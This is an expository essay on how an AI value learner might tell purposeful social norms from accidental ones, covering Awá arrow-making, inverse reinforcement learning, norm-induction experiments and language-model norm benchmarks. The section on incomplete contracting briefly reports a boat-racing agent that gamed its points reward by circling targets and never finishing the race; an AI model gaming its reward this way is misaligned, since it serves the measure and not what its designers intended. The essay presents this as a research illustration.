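# Function or accident: how an AI that learns values from human practice could tell which norms serve a purpose

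## The problem of learning values from what people do

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence in which a system, called a value learner, infers what people value from evidence such as their behaviour, instead of pursuing a goal that its designers fixed in advance. Much of this evidence comes from a group's practice, meaning the rules, institutions and habits that an observer can see its members live by. Some of these have benefits that people would miss if they ended. Others are left over from circumstances that no longer exist, and the behaviour can look the same in both cases. Telling the two apart is a problem for philosophers of biology and anthropologists as much as for computer scientists.

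Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, illustrate the problem with an imagined AI system that must learn to make arrows by watching the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people of the Brazilian Amazon. The system would see men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows between 1.4 and 1.7 metres long, cut to suit the owner's height. The men use only dark feathers. They smoke the shaft, point and feathers over a grill, then keep the arrows warm in smoke unless they bundle them away in the rafters of a hut. They carry far more arrows than they shoot. On nine foraging trips in one season, ethnographers counted 402 arrows carried and nine used, and the men killed most of the game with shotguns.

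Some of these steps plausibly help the arrow fly. Smoking the wood, for example, may give a harder, straighter shaft. Smoking the feathers and keeping finished arrows warm seem to add nothing, and a bright feather should steer an arrow as well as a dark one. The surplus is harder to judge. Carrying about 45 arrows per trip for each one used looks like waste, but a reserve that goes unused on nine trips could matter on the tenth. A designer who only wanted arrows would presumably want the system to copy the useful steps and skip the rest.

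A system that skipped the rest would be like one Awá man who makes arrows 2.3 metres long and fletches them with brightly coloured feathers, which among the Awá belong to ritual ornaments and to the world of spirits and ancestors. The other villagers mock him, and he is the only one who does not socialise with them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the arrow-making steps are rules, and that an AI system that ignored them would violate the Awá moral code. One man is weak evidence for this. The ethnographers treat his arrows as a further sign of his estrangement, so the villagers may be mocking him as much for being an outsider as for using the feathers.

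The ethnographers are wary of sorting the steps into useful and useless. In *Ontology of the self and material culture*, Hernando, Politis and González Ruibal (2010) argue that neither function nor symbolism alone explains Awá arrow-making, because making and using arrows is part of being an Awá man. That would help explain why the craft survived the spread of shotguns, while many other traditional technologies disappeared after contact with mainstream society in the 1970s. If they are right, a step in the process might do something other than help the arrow fly.

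### Norms, conventions and three questions

A norm is a shared classification of conduct as acceptable or not, upheld by sanctions. A sanction is any response to a violation that leaves the violator worse off, from a cold look to expulsion or a fine. If the bright feathers provoke the mockery, the mockery is a sanction and "dark feathers only" is a norm. A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, which people follow because others follow it. Driving on the left in Britain is a convention, and also a norm because the police punish drivers who ignore it. But many conventions need little or no enforcement, such as two friends always meeting at the same café.

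An observer can ask whether a practice is an enforced norm or only a habit, whether it has any effect, and whether people should keep it. These questions are easy to confuse, but answering one does not settle the others. The rule about feathers looks enforced but has no effect on flight. Smoking the shaft may improve the arrow whether or not anyone would object to a man who skipped it. Shops in a price-fixing agreement punish any member who undercuts the others, and this keeps prices high, but customers have good reason to want the agreement gone. A norm that has no effect may still be worth keeping, since people may be fond of a ceremony that achieves nothing.

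Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an enforced rule "silly" when one person's compliance gives nobody else a direct material benefit. Such a rule may still help hold a group together or matter a great deal to the people who follow it.

### What "accident" can mean

People who call a norm an accident may have any of three claims in mind.

A norm may be called accidental simply because it has no effect. For example, an office might require ties even though nothing about the work, the customers or the staff would change without them. A norm may also be called accidental because its effects don't explain why it exists. A town that closes its shops on Sundays for religious reasons also gives its shop workers a shared day off, but that benefit doesn't explain the rule if it played no part in why the town adopted or kept it. In a third sense, people need some norm of that kind, but its content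 could have been different. Traffic needs a rule about which side of the road to drive on, but either side would work.

A norm that has no effect today may exist because of an effect it used to have, so showing that it does nothing now does not show that it arose by chance. A norm can also be only partly accidental. Britain has a rule about which side to drive on because such a rule prevents collisions, but that may not explain why the British drive on the left. A learner that noticed only that the choice of side was arbitrary might conclude that the rule was dispensable, and could cause a collision by ignoring it. A learner that thought the British valued the left in itself would recommend driving on the left even in France, where everyone else drives on the right.

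The word "accident" is most useful if it means only a norm, or a feature of a norm, whose effects don't explain why it exists. The tie rule is then a norm without effect, which may or may not be an accident, and "left" is the arbitrary part of a convention.

### From conduct to reward

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why the simpler approach of telling an AI system what people value routinely fails. Their example is a boat-racing video game in which the company OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned. The system scored highly by circling around the targets that gave points, and never finished the race. The reward was close to what the designers wanted, but the difference was enough to cause this failure. Contracts between people have the same weakness. An order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't specify what happens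 if a hurricane destroys the crop. Law and custom fill such gaps between people, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that AI systems should learn to fill them in the same way, which requires working out what people's norms are.

The standard technique for inferring values from conduct is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the system searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. ("Function" here is the mathematical term and does not mean purpose.) *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) reverses the problem by starting with optimal behaviour and finding the reward function that it optimises. If a commuter always takes the longer road through the park, the method assigns some reward to the park. *Learning the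 Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to whole systems of values.

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward would not change any choice. Some of it shrinks when the observer watches the same person in new surroundings. If a commuter who takes the long road past a park also takes the long road where there is no park, the trees were probably not the reason. But the method assumes that behaviour is optimal apart from random mistakes, and people also make systematic ones. The observer therefore has to infer both what the person wants and how those wants lead to actions.

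### Why simplicity does not separate values from biases

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) is an early and influential analysis of this double inference. It describes a person by a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is the reward function and *p* is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy π. The policy specifies what the person does in every situation, and the planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with the evidence if *p*(*R*) = π. The paper then assumes that the observer knows π perfectly, so further observation could not help.

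Even so, every reward function remains possible. For any *R*, there is a planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives, and that planner together with *R* fits the evidence perfectly. A policy's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would. Whatever policy the learner adopts on someone's behalf, some reward function that fits the evidence gives that policy at least half the largest possible regret.

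The natural remedy is Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest account that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, and they exhibit three degenerate pairs that are about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward function that is zero everywhere;
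- a planner that greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that pays 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else;
- the same pair with both halves reversed, so that the planner seeks the lowest reward and the reward function penalises doing what π prescribes.

In the arrow example, the Awá man could want nothing and just go through the motions, want precisely to perform these motions, or hate performing them and reliably do what he hates. No one would find these readings sensible. A sensible one might be that he wants game and standing among his fellows, and has one or two mistaken beliefs about smoke. All four readings predict the same conduct in every situation.

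The reversal also works on sensible pairs. If (*p*, *R*) fits, so does (−*p*, −*R*), which describes a person who wants exactly the opposite and is exactly as bad at pursuing it as the first person is good at pursuing what they want. Adding a few symbols to a program for one pair turns it into a program for the other.

To show that the razor actively favours the degenerate pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be markedly more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue for this but do not prove it. They point out that an accurate account of human bias would have to specify how strongly each bias operates in each situation, that judgements of what counts as rational differ between cultures and even within one person, and that centuries of effort have produced no simple recipe.

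This is the weak step, because the argument works only if the sensible pair is more complicated than the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour. The pair may well be complicated, but human conduct comes from a messy brain in a varied world, and that shortest program might itself include something like real wants and real biases. The argument may also prove too much. Physicists who divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions face degenerate divisions as well, such as a law that does nothing and a starting condition that lists every later event, but they do not usually take this as a reason to give up on simplicity.

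One reply to the comparison with physics is that the choice between preferences has practical consequences, because an AI system will act on the ones it settles on. When two physical theories make identical predictions, as Armstrong notes in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, it makes no practical difference which one people use. The result about reversed pairs also does not need the disputed step. The programs for a person's values and for their opposites differ in length by at most a few symbols, and the correct one is not guaranteed to be shorter. So the claim that simplicity leads a learner astray is unproved, but even if the criticism is right, conduct and simplicity together do not guarantee the right answer.

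Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which observation cannot supply. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about who is behaving irrationally.

### What later work has added

Later research has mostly studied how much a learner can recover once it assumes something about how people choose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how much ambiguity remains under each of the standard models of choice, and exactly how far real behavior may depart from a model before the inferred reward is wrong. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that an explicit model of human irrationality can improve the inference. When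 the assumptions are weak, the learner can recover little. For example, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that an observer of a person who is still learning to act well can in general recover only the person's preferred action in each situation, with no ranking of the alternatives.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, get further by using several imperfect people. For each person, the learner receives an upper bound on how far they fall short of the best possible behaviour, and it discards every reward function under which they would fall further short. Adding people can only shrink the set of remaining reward functions. If the people vary enough, the set can narrow towards reward functions that make the best behaviour optimal, even though nobody demonstrated that behaviour. But someone has to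 supply the bounds, which are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and a flat reward function, under which all conduct is equally good, always stays in the set.

A learner might also intervene rather than only watch. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who chooses repeatedly among slot machines while an observer sees the choices but not the payouts. The user has a fixed bias, registering a win as a win with probability *u* and a loss as a win with probability *v*. A machine that pays out with probability μ therefore looks to the user like one that pays out with probability *u*μ + *v*(1 − μ). With *u* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.1, a machine that pays half the time looks like one that pays 45% of the time. The user then behaves exactly as an unbiased person would with a 45% machine, so the observer can't tell the two cases apart, however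 many choices it sees.

Intervening can help the observer detect some biases. If the user has confirmation bias and discounts bad news about a favourite machine, the observer can force a run of losses on it. An unbiased user will give up on the machine, while a biased one will keep playing. The same test can fail to detect the fixed bias. Whether watching alone could ever expose confirmation bias remains open.

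These results concern individuals' preferences. Norms add another difficulty, because a norm can have an effect that none of its followers wants or knows about. Anthropologists call a practice causally opaque when people follow it without knowing how, or whether, it works. Even a complete and correct list of what every Awá man wants would not reveal whether smoke has a useful effect on a feather. Sanctions give a learner more evidence than the arrows alone, but sanctions are also conduct, and the villagers who mock the man have wants and biases too.

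### Two ways to get it wrong

A value learner that cannot tell function from accident can preserve an accident or discard a function.

An office might print three copies of every report because three departments once kept paper files. The departments have since merged and the files are gone, but a manager still scolds anyone who prints only one copy. An AI assistant that learned from this office would print three copies, and might continue long after the manager retired. The rule originally had a purpose, but enforcing it no longer serves one. The assistant would make the same mistake with a rule that never had a purpose.

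In a restaurant kitchen, cooks call out "behind" when they pass a colleague with a hot pan, and they shout at a newcomer who forgets. The calls are a large part of why cooks rarely collide. A system that analysed a month of video would find thousands of calls and hardly any collisions, so it could easily mistake the call for ceremony and leave it out of the routine it designed for the kitchen's robots.

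Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a learner that can make both errors. It treats every enforced rule as equally important. This works well enough until keeping all the rules becomes too demanding, and then it cuts back on all of them equally. In a busy kitchen, it would be as likely to drop the warning about a hot pan as the rule about apron colour.

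## Telling an enforced norm from a mere habit

In many offices nearly everyone eats lunch at noon and nearly everyone wears shoes. Someone who eats at two o'clock attracts no attention, while someone who comes in barefoot gets stares and probably a word from the manager. These sanctions make wearing shoes a norm, and an observer who only counted how often people did each thing would miss the difference.

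Frequency can also mislead when people disapprove of something common. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, give the example of cheating, which is common although few people would call it permissible. Their system therefore records how often people do something separately from whether people approve of it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) gives an example of a norm that is not a convention. People encourage skilful woodworking, but a woodworker uses good technique partly because it makes a table stable, not merely because others use it.

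### What a sanction is evidence of

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines a sanction by its effect on behaviour. When someone in a given situation is more likely to do *a′* than *a*, information from other people is a sanction if adding it makes *a* more likely than *a′*. This definition covers more than penalties. When a woman tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave, even though the prime minister never hears of it and so is not punished. A learner can therefore use sanctions directed at other people, and even gossip about those people.

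To learn from a sanction, an observer has to work out which behaviour prompted it and whether it would have happened anyway. If a new employee arrives late and barefoot and the manager frowns, the manager could be reacting to the bare feet or the lateness, or may frown at everyone. Seeing how the manager reacts to a second employee who arrives barefoot but on time would help to show which explanation is right. In the Awá village, a learner would want to see how people treat a well-liked man who uses bright feathers.

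A lack of disapproval is also ambiguous. Olson and Forbus imagine a child visiting a steakhouse for the first time and seeing another child throw peanut shells on the floor. The newcomer looks for disapproval and sees none, so throwing shells is apparently not forbidden, but it could be either optional or obligatory. They use a form of probability theory that can assign weight to "obligatory or optional" as a pair, without dividing it between the two. Their system learns from plain statements such as "you should share", so this ambiguity does not arise.

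### Inferring rules from compliance

A learner that sees no sanctions can still find some evidence of a norm by asking whether people are acting against their own interests. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, studied how ordinary people do this. They asked 200 Americans about two scenes. In one, a restaurant customer could return a tray or leave it on the table. Participants thought a tray-return norm was less likely after the customer left the tray, and more likely again if an onlooker then asked the customer to return it.

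In their model, desires differ from person to person, while norms are shared. One customer who carries a tray across the room may like things tidy, but if ten do it, a norm is the better explanation. In the other scene, about littering, a model that included both norms and desires matched people's judgements better than a model with either alone. The results for the trays were less clear, and a model with only desires did about as well as the combined one.

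Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, turn the idea into a method for artificial agents. Their simulated agents gather apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. The learner starts with a list of 68 candidate rules. Some are prohibitions, such as a ban on taking apples from another agent's territory. Others are obligations with a trigger and a deadline, such as a rule that a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% dirty must clean it within 20 steps.

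For each candidate rule *ν*, the learner then works out how an agent would behave if it wanted apples but also followed that rule. It computes *Q*(*s*, *a*, *ν*), the long-run reward that an agent in situation *s* can expect from action *a*, counting a violation as a cost. It assumes that agents usually choose well but sometimes slip, so that

*P*(*a* | *s*, *ν*) ∝ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*, *ν*).

When the learner sees an action, it updates its belief in the rule by Bayes' theorem:

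new *P*(*ν*) ∝ *P*(*a* | *s*, *ν*) × old *P*(*ν*).

As an invented example, suppose that an agent standing next to a neighbour's apple would take it 80% of the time if there were no rule against it, and 10% of the time if there were one. Leaving the apple alone is then 4.5 times as likely if the rule exists (90% against 20%). A learner that began with 5% confidence in the rule would reach 52% after seeing an apple left alone twice, and 96% after four times. Seeing one theft after that would lower its confidence to 73%. If the apple were a rotten one that nobody wanted, leaving it alone would be equally likely with or without the rule, so the learner would learn nothing.

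In the main test, a learner watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. After 300 steps it had found 83% of the norms in force, while earlier methods that learned by trial and error needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the rules it had accepted were real, and that share was 6% when the experienced agents followed a single norm.

Many of the false rules came from coincidence. For example, the learner concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty, but the river never got that dirty, because the cleaner kept cleaning it. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The learner also judged each rule separately, so it tended to accept several near-copies of a true rule. It failed to accept one real rule, a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, and the learner's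 confidence in the duty stayed around 40%.

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) describes a similar problem. An apparent obligation may be something that agents do because they have no alternative, or because it benefits them most.

No agent in Oldenburg and Tan's experiments sanctioned another, though their framework allows it. This probably explains part of the over-learning. Even with sanctions, nobody would have reprimanded an agent for walking about beside a filthy river, and a learner that saw this go unpunished could have dropped the rule.

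In the same experiments, Oldenburg and Tan put three of these learners together with no experienced agents. Each took the others' tentative rule-following as evidence of rules, and they converged on a shared set of rules, many of which served no purpose. Learners that expect norms can therefore help to create them, which is a risk in a world with many such learners.

### Who is punishing, and why

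Adding sanctions helps only if the learner can interpret them. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, model an observer who watches an authority decide how to respond to an act. The observer assumes that the authority weighs up three things:

value of a response = *α*ₛ × (benefit to the authority) + *α*ₜ × (effect on the target) + *α*ⱼ × (fit between harshness and wrongness).

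The three weights describe the authority's motives: how selfish it is, how it feels about the target, and how much it cares about justice. The observer sees only the response and has to infer the weights and the wrongness of the act together, so its conclusion about any one of them depends on what it already believes about the others.

In the first of three studies, 358 people read about imaginary societies in which someone does something unfamiliar, such as "daxing", and an authority punishes that person harshly, mildly or not at all. If the story described the authority as caring about justice, participants took punishment as a sign that the act was wrong, and harsh punishment as a stronger sign. They inferred much less about the act from punishment by an authority that did not particularly care about justice. If they already believed the act was harmless, punishment mainly made the authority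 look biased.

By the same reasoning, an observer who suspects that the Awá villagers already disliked the arrow-maker should treat their mockery as weak evidence of a norm about feathers. But the observer needs some basis for suspecting this motive, and Armstrong and Mindermann argued that people's motives cannot be determined from their behavior alone.

### A debate club with a secret rule

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tests whether large language models can pick out an enforced norm. A newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B, answers difficult multiple-choice questions alongside two established GPT-5 nano agents. In each of three rounds, the established agents share their reasoning with the newcomer only if its last message obeyed a rule it hasn't been told. Otherwise they reply "No response." The newcomer gets more questions right when it can see their reasoning,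 so it has a reason to learn the rule. It mostly watches at first, and by the end of the 50 questions it always takes part.

The 48 rules are deliberately pointless, so that a model can't have learned them in training. Some require a check mark, a greeting or exactly three paragraphs. Others involve made-up words, such as "plok" in place of "therefore".

A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten debates largely failed to follow the rules, even with the much stronger Claude Sonnet in the role. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Wynn and colleagues then added what they call a normative module, a separate step in which a model rewrites the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

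- Direct Edit rewrites the message to match past conversations, without ever stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit writes down a rule from examples of correct behaviour and then applies it.
- Theory of Mind keeps track of what each agent seems to believe the rule is and how it enforces it.
- Contrastive compares messages that obeyed the rule with the newcomer's own messages that got no answer.

The modules helped a great deal, but unevenly. Direct Edit did best overall, with the newcomer following the rule about 61% of the time. Infer + Edit reached 63% on Gemma 4 31B but only 6% on Qwen3 8B. Rules about inserting a symbol or a fixed phrase were the easiest, at 61%, while rules about using a word an exact number of times were followed only 17% of the time. The 17% may reflect trouble with counting as much as trouble with norms, since a model can know that "true" must appear exactly twice and still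 miscount.

The more revealing experiment gave individual established agents habits that nobody enforced. The rule might be to include a smiley face, while one agent also wrote in lowercase and another often used exclamation marks. Modules that followed the rule better also copied more of these quirks. In one case, the Theory of Mind module found the rule, which was to include a lightning bolt, but it also treated a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required in every message. In another, the rule was to include a star, but the Contrastive module missed it and named only "velmish".

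How much this reveals depends on the module. In Direct Edit, the model is instructed to make the message fit the patterns in past conversations, with no mention of sanctions, so it is following instructions when it copies quirks. The Contrastive module is a fairer test because it receives both answered and unanswered messages and is instructed to find the smallest rule that explains the difference. It and the Theory of Mind module still copied quirks, though somewhat fewer.

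This is hard partly because copying everything works. A newcomer that adopts the rule and all the quirks gets a full reply every time, so it never learns from its own experience which feature mattered. To find out, it would have to leave one out and see whether the reply still came. Wynn and colleagues end by asking, "would this response have been sanctioned without behavior X?"

They also tried to give the newcomer a reason to be selective by limiting its messages to 200 words and giving the established agents wordy habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or a full alphabet of alliterative sentences. The newcomer and the modules were told about the limit. A learner that understood the rule would have kept it and dropped the sonnet. Instead, accuracy and rule-following fell with nearly every module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, which had been the best, both fell by more than half.

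Wynn and colleagues conclude that the apparent norm learning was indiscriminate imitation. The quirks and the false rule descriptions support this. The fall in rule-following is weaker evidence, because sonnets also clutter the conversations the modules learn from and could have made the rule harder to spot. The models inside the modules were also fairly small.

### NormGym

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models and made the sanctions easier to see. A newcomer walks around a simple grid laid out as a café, where six to ten agents are subject to a hidden norm. Whenever an agent breaks the norm, a red X appears on that agent for one step. The 50 norms are all arbitrary and govern where agents may go, when and how they may move, how they queue, and who may use which seats and doors. For example, one requires everyone to leave by the left door, and another allows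 movement only on even-numbered turns.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm and keeps a written guess at it throughout. It then carries its final guess into new episodes, some in the same café and some in another setting such as a bank or a library. Li and colleagues arranged the new episodes so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer completes its task without violating the norm.

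| | Joint success, same layout | Joint success, new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human attempt per norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did twice as well when it was told the norm, so most of its failures came from not finding the norm rather than being unable to follow it. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, which makes about four attempts per norm, and Li and colleagues kept only the best attempt at each. The human figure therefore shows that people can solve the tasks, not how well a typical person would do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now have stronger models than the ones in the table.

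The models made poor use of what they saw happen to other agents. Their guesses improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw agents comply. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol's hypothesis was that agents must not move within six cells of a member of another social group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves, and none drew a red X. Every violation in NormGym draws one, so a single such move was enough to rule out the hypothesis. The model dropped it only after drawing a red X itself. Most of the human participants, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own mistakes.

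Like Oldenburg and Tan's learner, the models inferred rules that didn't exist. When Li and colleagues broke down Claude Opus 5's final guesses into separate rules, 43% were invented. For one queueing norm, the model described the queue correctly but added an exit route and several no-go areas. The joint success score doesn't penalize a model for inventing rules if it still finishes its task, but a household robot that invented no-go areas would be a nuisance.

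A result from Li and colleagues goes against the bleaker reading of Wynn and colleagues' experiment. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that drew no sanctions, such as pausing after every move. The model never mistook the habit for the norm and kept its perfect score on six of the eight, but it did worse on two norms about forbidden doors. The test was an easy one, since the model already handled these norms well. Still, it suggests that when sanctions are clear, a strong model can often ignore a mere habit, even one that everybody shares.

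Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The model's joint success rose from zero to at most 13.7%, and it still barely revised its guesses after watching others.

### Children copy too much as well

Like language models, people can copy needless behaviour. Psychologists call this over-imitation when the actions are visibly unnecessary for the goal. Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, in *‘Over-imitation’*, trace the research to a 2005 experiment by Horner and Whiten, in which an adult showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a treat out of a puzzle box. Some of the adult's actions did nothing. When the box was opaque, both species tended to copy everything, which was reasonable because they couldn't see which actions mattered. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees skipped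 the useless actions, but the children still copied them.

Many children who copy needless actions seem to know that the actions are pointless. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, 62% of the children copied a needless action at least once, and those who copied one later rated it as more irrational than the other children did. This seems to count against one explanation, described by Evans et al. (2018), that children copy everything automatically. On that account, blanket copying wastes some effort but helps children learn practices whose workings they can't see.

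Another explanation is that children see the extra actions as part of how one ought to do the task. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe experiments in which a puppet takes its turn after the child and goes straight for the reward. Children often object, without prompting, that the puppet did the task wrong.

Children's over-imitation also varies with the task, the actions and the setting, according to Hoehl and colleagues' review of 54 studies. Wynn and colleagues point to a 2016 experiment by Keupp and others in which preschoolers copied fewer useless actions when copying had a drawback, and they contrast this with their models, which kept copying under the word limit. The contrast is suggestive, but the two situations are quite different, because a child facing a puzzle box is not trying to work out which of several habits will get it excluded from a conversation. Children will also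 give up rewards to copy faithfully if an adult presents the actions as the point of the game.

Children are not especially good at detecting enforcement either. In the puppet experiments, nobody had enforced the useless action until the child, mistaking a habit for a norm, objected. That objection was the first step towards making the habit a norm.

### What these tests leave out

The sanctions in both tests are far more consistent and easier to interpret than those a value learner would meet. A refusal or a red X follows every violation, and the agents imposing it hold no grudges, so the question of motive that Radkani and colleagues study never arises. NormGym also includes at least one agent that breaks the norm while the newcomer is learning. Some real norms, such as wearing shoes in an office, are so well established that hardly anyone breaks them, so an observer may wait a long time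 to see a sanction.

The rules are also pointless by design. This is sensible, because a model might already know a useful rule or guess it from its purpose, and then the test would not measure learning from sanctions. But both tests therefore measure only whether a learner can detect enforcement, not whether it can judge what a rule is for. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge a similar limit in their own agents, which learn norms and then follow them, whereas people can reason about a norm's function and adapt it to new circumstances.

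A learner that scored perfectly on both tests would still have no basis for ranking a kitchen's warning about hot pans above its rule about aprons. And if it kept only what people enforced, it might stop smoking the arrow shafts, because nobody needs to enforce a practice when a man who skips it can see that his arrows don't fly straight.

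## Function as the effect that explains why a norm persists

To rank a kitchen's warning about hot pans above its rule about aprons, a learner needs some idea of what it means for a rule to have a function. A rule's function can't be defined as whatever the rule does, because some effects are incidental. Calling "behind" prevents collisions and also makes the kitchen louder, but nobody thinks the noise is its function. *The Strangeness of Functions* (Garson, 2019) makes the same observation about noses, which help people breathe and also hold up their glasses. A thing can also have a function that it fails to perform. A stomach that has shut down after a drug overdose still has the function of digesting food.

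Asking why the thing is there helps with both problems. People have noses because noses help them breathe, and not because noses hold up glasses. A stomach fails when it can't do the thing that explains why people have stomachs. This gives a schema:

*X* has function *F* if and only if *X* is there because it does *F*.

Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025), in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, apply the schema to rituals, rules and organisations as well as to organs. They distinguish it from another common use of "function", which refers to what a part currently contributes to a larger system. Someone might use a knife to tighten a loose screw, for example, but that is not why knives exist.

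### How an effect can explain its own cause

The schema seems to reverse the order of cause and effect. A kitchen must have the call before the call can prevent a collision, so it is hard to see how preventing collisions could explain why the kitchen has it.

The effects of earlier calls partly explain later ones, so no call has to cause itself. Last year's calls prevented collisions, so the cooks kept calling and taught newcomers to do the same. Biologists explain traits in the same way. Tim Caro, for example, thinks zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. If so, flies bit striped ancestors less, those ancestors left more offspring, and the offspring inherited the stripes. This is a claim about the past, and evidence could refute it. As Garson points out, Caro collected historical data on where tsetse flies lived, since stripes can't have spread by deterring flies that weren't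 there.

The philosopher Larry Wright gave the account its modern form in 1973. He proposed that *F* is the function of *X* when *X* is there because it does *F*, and *F* is a consequence of *X*'s being there. Christopher Boorse soon offered a counterexample in which a laboratory hose springs a leak and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist who would have mended it. The leak is still there because it knocked the scientist out, so it meets both conditions, but it hardly has a function.

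Later versions exclude the leak by requiring a history of selection. Karen Neander (1991) defines an organ's function as whatever earlier organs of that type did that led natural selection to favour them. Ruth Millikan's 1984 definition suits customs better because it doesn't mention genes. It requires that a thing be a copy of earlier things and exist partly because those earlier things did *F*. This excludes the leak, which isn't a copy of anything.

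Garson's generalised version does not require copying, so a trait can also get a function by outlasting its rivals because of what it does. For example, a child who keeps the joke that gets a laugh and drops the others has selected among jokes by trial and error, without copying any of them. Hard rocks on a beach also outlast soft ones. To avoid giving the rocks functions, Garson counts only rivals within a population whose members affect each other's chances of lasting.

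Retention matters for norms because a group may have only one rule on a subject, and no other group may ever copy it. If a village keeps its rule about the well because the rule keeps the water clean, despite several proposals to scrap it, then keeping the water clean is the rule's function.

Some norms persist in much the same way as the leak. A rule against criticising the rules may last because it silences anyone who would change it. If rival rules died out because they lacked this protection, then silencing critics is the rule's function. That conclusion seems reasonable, though having this function doesn't count in the rule's favour.

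### What does the selecting

To say that cooks call "behind" because it prevents collisions is to make a claim about the habit's history. Cooks or kitchens must once have differed in whether they called. Preventing collisions must be why the habit passed from cook to cook, or why it survived in a kitchen where other habits didn't. If the habit became common by chance, it has no function in this sense, even if it does prevent collisions.

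Several processes could have selected this norm. Cooks might imitate the habits of a famous restaurant. They might thank colleagues who call, or give them better shifts. Restaurants whose cooks keep burning each other might lose staff and close, leaving the restaurants that use the call. Or a chain might buy up restaurants and force its own rules on them.

The function depends on which of these happened. Suppose the habit of shouting survives only because head chefs promote cooks who shout, since shouting makes a kitchen sound disciplined. Its function is then to please head chefs, and preventing burns is an accidental benefit, like the nose's holding up glasses. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa give the example of the bulldog's flat face, which does nothing for the dog's survival. Breeders selected it because people liked it, so its function is to please people. Organisations often adopt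 a procedure because it looks legitimate and so helps them win grants or attract ambitious staff, whether or not it makes the work more efficient.

Imitation is especially likely to spread habits that do nothing. People who copy a successful farmer often can't tell whether the success comes from the farmer's ploughing, cooking or sacrifices to the spirits, and may copy all three. The sacrifices would then be common, but not because of any effect they have. Copying successful people can be useful on the whole and still spread useless or even harmful practices.

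Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa treat deliberate design mainly as a source of new variants, though it might also seem to be a kind of selection, since a designer picks one option from several. A designer's intentions help to explain where a rule came from, but the rule may last for other reasons. For example, inventors first made air-filled bicycle tyres to reduce vibration, and manufacturers then won over a different group of customers by promoting the tyres as fast. The Young Men's Christian Association was founded to spread religion, but it gradually opened to people of all ages and faiths, and its purpose shifted towards building character through exercise and social activities.

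### Elster's missing feedback loop

Many sociologists distrust functional explanations, in part because of the social theorist Jon Elster. In 1983 Elster argued that one can explain an institution or pattern of behaviour *X* by its effect *F* on some group *Z* only when five conditions hold, and that together they are enough:

1. *X* causes *F*;
2. *F* benefits *Z*;
3. the people who produce *X* do not intend *F*;
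4. the people in *Z* do not recognise *F*, or at least do not recognise that *X* causes it;
5. *F* maintains *X* through a feedback loop that passes through *Z*.

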